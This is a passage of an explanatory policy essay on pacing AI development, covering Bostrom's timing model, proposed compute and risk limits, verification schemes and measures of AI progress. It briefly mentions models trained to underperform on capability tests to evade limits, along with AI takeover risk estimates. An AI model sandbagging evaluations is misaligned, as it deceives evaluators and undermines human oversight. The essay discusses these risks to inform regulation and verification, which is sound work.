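The critics also think Bostrom misjudges what living people want. Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, commented under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves this out. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. His reply addresses families but not the wish that humanity should continue, which he agreed would need a separate analysis.

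Another reader calculated how much even a modest concern for future generations would lengthen the delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is eight months, which gives people 1,120 expected years of life. If they would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, they should wait 11 years, which leaves them 1,008. So the advice to hurry is fragile, at least in cases like this one, because a small sacrifice of expected life greatly reduces the risk.

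One objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says his risk figure could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. Under that reading, a policy could certainly kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Each person, not knowing who would survive, would have 42 expected years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. In the simplest model, this policy is exactly as good as a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call the policy monstrous. But for someone who cares at all about future generations, the gamble is even worse, because the policy leaves survivors who could have descendants.

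Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that he never meant to call such a risk acceptable. His later models include other considerations. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. The reader answered that the problem remains in the later models, though with smaller numbers. If a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the time-dependent model comes while the risk is still 32%. Jones also treats the two kinds of risk as equivalent, but acknowledges that many people don't and that their view could justify more caution.

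Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also accuses Bostrom of making a case for speed while still being able to say that he was only exploring one moral view. He is very worried that policymakers will use the paper.

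In his replies to readers, Bostrom said he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but thinks it could be one voice in a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories share the decision. He said it helps to work out what each theory implies separately, and that evaluating a choice is different from deciding who should make it. Both answers are reasonable, and he states in the paper that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But its abstract and conclusion present the surgery comparison as the right way to think about superintelligence without adding that this depends on counting only existing people, so Häggström's fear that others will read the paper as general advice is justified.

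### What the answer turns on

Almost the same equation applies to the impersonal question. Suppose that only humanity's survival matters, and that a successful launch would end a yearly extinction risk of b from other causes. The best time to launch is then when kP = b(1 − P), with b replacing the individual death rate. If b is 0.1%, the yearly risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the loss from waiting is far smaller than it is for people who want to live to see the launch.

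The table gives the best wait for a starting risk of 50%, with the risk at launch in brackets. The first two rows use Bostrom's constant death rate.

| What counts | Fast safety progress (k = 1) | Moderate (k = 0.1) | Slow (k = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life of people alive now | 3 years (2%) | 9 years (19%) | No wait (50%) |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 3 years (2%) | 12 years (16%) | 29 years (37%) |
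| Humanity's survival | 6 years (0.1%) | 39 years (1%) | 170 years (9%) |

Under all three views, the recommended wait is between three and six years if safety progress is fast, so people with very different values could support the same pause. If progress is slow, the recommended wait ranges from zero to 170 years, depending on which moral view one holds.

When to launch also depends on the starting risk. With moderate progress and no discounting, someone who counts only living people should launch immediately if they put the risk below 19%, while someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait until the risk is below 1%.

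The most important unknown is k, which nobody has measured for AI and which depends on what people do with a delay. It could be high if a company stops training new models and moves its researchers to alignment, but close to zero if the company just releases the same model six months later. In the second case, the delay would cause deaths without making anyone safer. If a delay handed the lead to a less careful developer, k could even be negative. The risk would then grow with every year of waiting, so anyone who meant to launch eventually should launch immediately.

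## What a slowdown would restrict, and how compliance would be checked

The models of delay treat waiting as a single decision. In practice, a government or a group of companies has to decide who must stop doing what, and the best-known attempt did not specify most of this. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked "all AI labs" to "immediately pause" any training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly.

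The open letter's term "powerful" has no unit of measurement. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, suggested that the pause could cover training runs above some amount of computation, but gave no figure. It also mentions models "larger than GPT-4", but size is a different measure, because a small model trained for longer can outperform a large one. Only OpenAI knew the exact threshold by either measure, because the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety.

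The letter was no clearer about who had to stop or for how long. It addressed "all AI labs", while the FAQs referred to a very small pool of companies without naming them. The pause was to last "at least" six months, which sets a minimum but no maximum. The organisers wanted companies to spend the time writing shared safety rules, but they did not make the end of the pause depend on those rules being written. They also admitted that the government measures they wanted would take longer than six months.

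Nobody outside the companies could have told whether they were complying with the letter. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". OpenAI might therefore have met the letter's main demand for a while without changing its plans. Altman also complained, correctly, that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Six months later, work on advanced AI was still moving fast, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023).

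### What a rule could limit

People have since proposed limits on nearly every stage of building and releasing a model.

| Target | Unit | Rule | Who measures | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP per training run | No run above a fixed number | Inspectors in data centres | Better algorithms get more from each FLOP |
| Research compute | Share or total of a company's compute | A cap, such as 15%, or a rising tax | Auditors with the company's logs | Labelling research as customer service |
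| Serving customers | Share of compute | At least 70% | Auditors inside the company | Training on what customers' use produces |
| Published safety work | Share of compute | At least 25% | Auditors, and anyone who reads the results | Capabilities research under a safety label |
| Models used for AI research | Months since training ended | At least nine | Auditors who can see how staff use each model | Calling the research something else |
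| Data centres | Buildings or megawatts | No new ones | Planning authorities | Moving existing chips from customers to research |
| Releases | Weeks between frontier models | A minimum gap | Anyone with a calendar | Carrying on in private |
| Capability | Score on a set of tests | No model above a ceiling | Evaluators with access to unreleased models | Models that underperform on purpose |
| Risk | Chance of catastrophe per month | No more than about 1% per company | A panel of risk assessors | Pressure on the assessors |

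*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes two thresholds for training compute. Training below the lower one would need no approval or monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar plan in which states would ban all training above a set amount of compute, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips as factories make them.

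A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* proposes also restricting research that undermines the threshold, but policing research is far more intrusive than counting chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before.

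A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025. The group projects that about 30 models will have passed it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also considers thresholds set relative to the largest training run so far, which it estimates would cover between 6 and 35 models. A relative threshold is a good way to decide who must report to a regulator, but it can't cap the size of training runs, because it rises whenever somebody trains a larger model.

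The bigger problem is that a training run is only part of developing a model. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, so a pretraining cap at the older model's level would not have stopped it. Counting reinforcement learning towards the cap would help but would still leave out the experiments before the final run. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* puts final training runs at only about 10% of the compute that companies use for research and development, though the figure comes mainly from an estimate for one company in one year.

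**Research compute.** The same essay therefore recommends limiting each company's total research compute with a hard cap and a tax that rises as the company approaches it. Individual training runs would have a separate limit. The essay favours caps where harm could arrive suddenly, and taxes where it grows gradually, as with job losses. A tax lets the most valuable research continue, but it gets weaker as AI becomes more profitable and companies become willing to pay more.

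A company could evade a cap by splitting in two, so the rule would have to count related companies together. Caps on individual companies also restrain only the leaders, which lets the companies behind them catch up. Sacks might welcome that, but it would make the race closer.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap of 15%. In their example of moving compute, a company cuts the share it uses for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share it uses to serve customers from 19% to 51%.

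**Customers and safety.** The AI Futures Project gets a similar result by setting minimum shares of compute for other uses. If 70% of compute must serve outside customers and 25% must go to published safety work, only 5% is left for improving models. Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause. A company could get around this by having a friendly customer generate training data with its model and send the data back, so the AI Futures Project would bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. It would start the safety share at around 5%, which is low enough to do little harm even if a company used all of it to improve capabilities. It would raise the share once the rules were working.

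**Older models for research.** The group's nine-month rule should appeal to sceptics because making researchers use older models does little to hold them back if AI doesn't speed up AI research much. If it does, the rule slows progress most when progress would otherwise be fastest. Deciding what counts as research is hard, though. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug in the billing system is not doing AI research, but one who asks for the same help with the training system probably is.

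A ban on new data centres would be easy to check because building sites are hard to hide, but it would affect customers as much as research. A company short of chips could serve fewer customers and continue its research as before. The ban would also hold back specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses little risk.

Release dates are even easier to check. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a minimum gap between a company's frontier releases that grows by about two weeks each time, up to a limit of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. If a company now releases a model every six weeks and the gap grows from there to 24 weeks, its next nine releases would take 144 weeks instead of 54. But if the company kept training at full speed in private, the model it released in week 144 would be as good as the one it would have had by then without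 the rule. The public would get fewer and larger jumps, and the company would have longer to use each model before releasing it.

### Easy to check or close to the goal

Rules for AI could restrict things that are easy to count, such as chips, dates and hours of computation, or they could restrict dangerous development itself, which is much harder to prove. The things that are easy to count affect risk only indirectly, so a company could obey a compute cap and still build something dangerous, or exceed the cap while doing something harmless.

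An input rule such as a compute cap can discourage safety. Suppose a company discovers a much safer way to build models that needs ten times as much computation. Switching to it under a compute cap would put the company far behind its rivals, whereas a ceiling on risk would give the company more freedom for switching. The AI Futures Project therefore considers a risk ceiling the best rule in principle. It also points out that a fixed share of research compute gains most of its extra time at fairly low levels of capability, when people can do less with it.

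The group's example of a risk ceiling begins when AI can fully automate coding. The group supposes that, at full speed, AI would then take 18 months to outperform top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Good regulation might cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three frontier companies, a 40% risk comes to about 1% per company per month.

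If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk of disaster for 17 months, the total risk would be about 40%, since the chance of avoiding disaster would be 0.99⁵¹, or 60%. But a slowdown would lengthen that period. Over 30 months, the monthly ceiling for each company would have to be just under 0.6% to keep the total risk at 40%. The group calls even its own figure enormously high. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

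It would be very hard to tell whether a company was under the ceiling. Several assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate the risk, and the regulator would take a weighted average. The regulator could seldom tell from events which assessor was right. If a company's true risk were 3% a month, three times the limit, there would still be a 69% chance of a year without a catastrophe. The assessors would also have to agree on when a takeover begins. It might be when a company's head can no longer switch off its data centre, or only when a billion people are dead. The earlier point is harder to define but more useful, because governments may have lost the power to intervene by the later one.

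Capability tests fall between the two. They measure danger better than a count of chips does, but evaluators can test a model only once it exists, and companies might train it to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Al Ramiah and colleagues object more fundamentally to using tests as the main limit, because nobody can write a test for a danger they haven't thought of.

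The most practical arrangement is probably for auditors to enforce shares of compute from month to month, and for the government to use capability tests to decide whether the shares should change. Companies would then have a clear rule to follow that was somewhat connected to what their models could do.

### Checking the chips that companies declare

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare restrictions on compute to income tax, where the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money and auditors later check the accounts. They would like some limits built into the chips, so that an oversized training run wouldn't work, but they acknowledge that this hardware is not ready. For now, enforcement has to rely more on checks. The July 2026 employees' statement accepted that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune (2026) reported.

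One missing tool is a reliable account of how each company uses its chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research depends on such an account, including limits that don't mention compute. For example, a company barred from using its newest model for research could still do so on chips that no auditor is watching.

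In the full version of Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company's accounts list every job its chips do, with the type of chip, the hours used, the model and the purpose. An independent auditor checks the records, and the company publishes the totals. For example, a company with 100,000 identical chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the recorded jobs add up to 65 million, the auditor can ask about the other 7 million, and the company has to show that the chips were idle for those hours.

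Auditors can find missing hours more easily than they can catch false labels. A company under pressure to slow down would have a strong reason to label research as something else, and Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not handle such mislabeling. They think extra measures could limit the auditors' error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. An audit with that margin of error could show that a company had made a large cut, but not whether a company close to the cap had complied.

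Auditors embedded in the company, with access to its systems and staff, would help check the labels because they could ask the people running a job what it was for. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough for some rules. It also suggests using AI as an auditor, since the company could protect its trade secrets by wiping the AI's memory afterwards.

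Governments checking on each other need stronger evidence, because a state could falsify a company's records and frighten its employees into silence. They could attach monitoring devices to the cables in a data centre. Chips training one large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips answering customers' questions usually need to exchange much less. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell apart from customer use, because a model spends much of that stage of training attempting tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers' questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes starting with on-site inspectors, who would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones.

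The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This estimate covers only data centres that inspectors know about. One scheme would need special-purpose hardware in each data centre and a separate centre that both sides trusted. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the recorded work at the trusted centre and check whether the results matched what the operator had declared, without either side learning the other's secrets.

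### Chips that nobody declares

Unmonitored chips, or "dark compute", are a harder problem. Supporters of an agreement have some good reasons for optimism. AI chips are expensive and specialised, few companies can make them, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory, although chips already sold are harder to find.

The AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the US and China, called Plan A, aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI compute, but the remaining 1% could be enough to exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that Grok-3 was the first to pass. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has the equivalent of 20 million top AI chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The remaining 1% would be 200,000 chips. If one country had them all in one place, they could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations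 in 100 days.

How much this matters depends on how strict the agreement is. A secret project with 1% of the world's chips will struggle to get ahead if everyone else is still advancing at half speed, but it could take the lead if everyone else has stopped. Strict agreements therefore need better verification than mild ones. That verification may also need to keep improving, because exceeding the limit gets cheaper every year and the reward for doing so grows.

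*The Closing Window* would let people keep running today's models, on the grounds that they can't cause a catastrophe. Once somebody had trained a model that could, checking compliance would be harder still, because inspectors would have to monitor even small groups of chips capable of running it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) treats detecting violations as a lower standard than verifying compliance. Verification means being able to conclude that nobody has cheated, rather than just finding evidence when somebody does, so it requires confidence that inspectors would have noticed cheating. For example, suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, and inspectors find nothing. If they would catch half of all cheats, the chance falls only to 11%. If they would catch 95%, it falls to about 1%.

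Anthropic thinks even detection will be much harder for AI than for earlier weapons. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, the chips have many legitimate uses, and a country that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. This is compatible with the Oxford group's optimism, because a government might verify everything that happens in declared data centres and still worry about undeclared ones.

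*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, adds that no technical system removes the need for trust. Each side must still trust the inspectors, their equipment, the rules for classifying work and the other side's first declaration of how many chips it has. Monitoring also can't give a government a reason to stay in an agreement that no longer suits it. Both objections are sound, but they apply to arms control in general, and governments have still signed useful treaties.

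### Trigger, ending and judge

Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, as well as how compliance would be checked. The 2023 letter called for a pause to start "immediately" but didn't specify what would lift it or who would adjudicate.

A later trigger could make better use of the time, but someone has to recognise when it has been reached. The AI Futures Project wants strong limits to begin roughly when companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. They worry that by the time everyone agreed it had happened, companies might have passed more dangerous milestones, which is one reason they want to try out moderate limits now. Limits could also take effect automatically as soon as some measurement crossed a set threshold, without waiting for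 officials to meet.

A pause can end on a set date or when a goal is met. A date is easy to check, but it may arrive before the safety work is done. The ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute demanded in 2025 avoids that problem because it would last until there was scientific consensus and public support. But a government that wanted to keep the ban could always cite a scientist who disagreed as evidence that there was no consensus.

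Somebody therefore has to settle disputes over what is allowed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for including almost nothing about how the US and China would make decisions. The plan does describe in detail how they would make their computing power visible, and how each could destroy the other's if the agreement broke down. But the two governments could agree on exactly how many chips were running and still disagree about whether a new training method was allowed.

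Anthropic has also written that it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems for checking compliance existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a sensible position for a company that believes one reckless competitor creates most of the danger. Anthropic thinks a company that stopped alone would mainly change which company was in the lead.

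The promise is a weak commitment, though. "Expect" leaves room for a change of mind, and Anthropic doesn't define which developers are near enough to the frontier to count, so if one small company refused to join, Anthropic could say its condition was unmet. Nobody can test the promise until the checking systems exist, but Anthropic can speed up their development and has said it will help build them.

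### A complete definition

In November 2026, two months after the company heads endorsed pacing, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". He expects governments to try pacing soon and thinks they will choose a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

A California bill, SB 27, is a good deal more precise than the 2023 letter. It would limit the share of compute that the largest developers spend on frontier research, and would make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that it applies to developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Both limits would start on 1 April 2027. The waiting period runs from the last change to a model's weights,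 so a company couldn't avoid it by quietly updating an old model. During the wait, the company could still test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. (Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.)

A testable definition of a slowdown has to specify seven things. The table compares the 2023 letter with a hypothetical rule that specifies all seven.

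| Field | The 2023 letter | An invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Training of AI systems | Compute spent on capabilities research |
| Threshold | "More powerful than GPT-4" | 15% of a company's compute in any month |
| Parties | "All AI labs" | Every company that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year |
| Start | Immediately | 1 July 2027 |
| End | After at least six months | 30 June 2029, unless the legislature renews it |
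| Exemptions | AI development in general | Safety research, if the company publishes the results |
| Measurer | Nobody named | Two named auditors with access to all chip records, and a court to settle disputes |

Under the hypothetical rule, if an auditor found that a company had used 30% of its compute for capabilities research in March 2028, the auditor could call it a breach, and the company could not claim to have understood the rule differently. If the figure were 18%, the two sides would probably go to court over measurement error.

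## Measuring how fast AI is advancing

A company could keep to a 15% cap on research compute and still improve its models as fast as before, if its researchers used their remaining chips more efficiently. Finding out whether a rule has slowed AI progress therefore requires measuring the progress itself, which is harder than counting chips.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on every task six times and fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls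 as tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish several times faster than people. A model with that horizon may also succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

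The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later put the doubling time at 131 days, a little over four months, for models released since 2023. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, writes that the faster trend surprised her. She had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, already had a horizon of about 12 hours.

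The main problem with the time horizon is that METR has been running out of hard tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were about that long. When a model solves nearly everything else, a few successes or failures on those five tasks can change the estimate a lot. METR has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. "We're increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there," said METR's Joel Becker in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*.

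In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models kept improving quickly at work that a computer can check, but did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. A time horizon measured on coding tasks is therefore weak evidence of how soon AI could choose its own research directions.

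Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor isn't equally hard at every length either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so the scale works better for recent models than for older ones.

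### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. It borrows a method from exam design. Suppose a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty b. The model's chance of answering correctly is then

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. Harder tests can then take over as models master the old ones, and models that never took the same test can still go on the same scale. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

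Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Models without reasoning training, which don't work through a problem step by step before answering, have gained about 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, lists a more recent record of 174. But it lists the original GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch lists it at 126, so a growth rate that combines figures from the two sources would be unreliable.

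Two of Epoch's datasets give Gemini 3 Pro different scores, 154.0 and 153.1, although the model hadn't changed. At 14 points a year, that gap equals more than three weeks of progress, which matters when the question is a few months of delay.

An index can also make uneven progress look general. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results and tested how well each predicted later ones. It found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests, but not in a fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts allowed. The three that accelerated rely heavily on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Several curves fitted almost equally well, so the paper couldn't give a precise rate for the acceleration.

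### Why one benchmark is not enough

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out for itself how unfamiliar environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, as its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

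Nearly 30 points of that result came from the software around the model, which a company can rewrite without training anything. The test also can't measure further progress on the adapted setup, which has already reached the maximum score of 100%. Anyone who relied on ARC-AGI-3 alone would conclude that AI had barely started in March, advanced very quickly for eight months and then stopped.

### Compute and algorithms

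Inputs have no upper limit, so their growth is easier to express as a rate. Globaia puts compute growth at fivefold a year, while Thomas Kwa of METR uses threefold. They may be counting different things, since a company's largest training run can grow faster than its total supply of chips.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because researchers have to infer it from how much compute different models needed to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to efficiency growing between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows between 9-fold and 26-fold. That range is too wide to show whether algorithmic progress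 has slowed modestly.

Prices give a more current hint of how fast AI is advancing. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. But prices also depend on chip costs and the profit margins companies choose, so they could fall quickly even if the most capable models stopped improving.

### Measures from inside the companies

The debate over pacing has led companies to publish more about their own research. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute.

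IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method for the first of these. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated the task on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). By this method, Claude led 26% of the research in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

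Using Claude as both investigator and judge allows thousands of tasks to be rated, but if every copy of Claude tends to overrate AI's contribution, the result will be too high. The share of work AI does is also different from the gain in speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole job would take 74% as long, so research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

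*Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses 6% to 12% of its compute for safety, depending on what counts as safety. Anthropic measured this share over a single week in July. It notes that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share is a poor measure of total effort. A law requiring a minimum share would first need to define what counts as safety.

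**Code and researchers' output.** Anthropic has also reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa tried to work out what this implies for researchers' total output. A standard economic formula makes output depend on code and on everything else, such as choosing experiments:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, β is ½. Producing eight times as much code, with other work unchanged, then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. But AI may write more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.8 lowers the output multiplier to about 2.1. Researchers may also be producing a lot of code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's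 central estimate is 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

Even if it is right, the company as a whole wouldn't advance 2.5 times as fast, because experiments need chips as well as people. Under a common assumption about how much each matters, research would go about 1.7 times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that it didn't expect overall progress to speed up as much.

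Asking researchers how much AI helps them is even less reliable. METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. In METR's earlier experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

**An outside estimate.** From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much research had accelerated. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their main estimate, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered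 the estimate to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its staff were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

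In a public document in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

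In October, Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes a 29 November interview in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities.

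The two statements could both be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI might be doing more and more of the research just to keep progress steady. In that case, taking the AI away would slow the company down, even though adding it had not visibly sped up progress.

### What "half the pace" means

On a test scored from 0 to 100%, the same slowdown can look very large or not show up at all, depending on when someone measures it. Suppose a model's ability rises steadily and its score follows the curve the ECI uses. If the score takes a year to go from 1% to 99% at full speed, it takes two years at half speed.

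| Months | Score at full speed | Score at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 6 | 50% | 9% |
| 12 | 99% | 50% |
| 24 | Almost 100% | 99% |

In the first six months, the slower developer gains 8 points and the faster one gains 49. In the second year, the slower developer gains 49 points and the faster one gains less than one. Anyone who looked only at the second year's scores would think the slowdown had sped AI up.

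On METR's scale, "half the pace" can mean at least two things. Suppose the time horizon starts at 16 hours and would double every four months, reaching 128 hours after a year, a gain of 112. Halving that gain would bring the horizon to 72 hours, while doubling the doubling time to eight months would bring it to only about 45. A company that gained half as many hours could therefore truthfully claim to have halved its pace, even though its exponential growth rate had fallen by less than a third.

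On the ECI, a drop from 14 points a year to 7 would mean that progress had halved only if a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Without such a scale, a claim that progress has halved has no clear meaning.

Measuring the slowdown in time avoids most of Lewis's objection. AI progress is at half pace if models take two years to reach the level they would otherwise have reached in one. This measure requires a test that shows which of two models is better, but the test doesn't need to show by how much. It also requires an estimate of when models would have reached that level without the policy.

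### How long a slowdown takes to show

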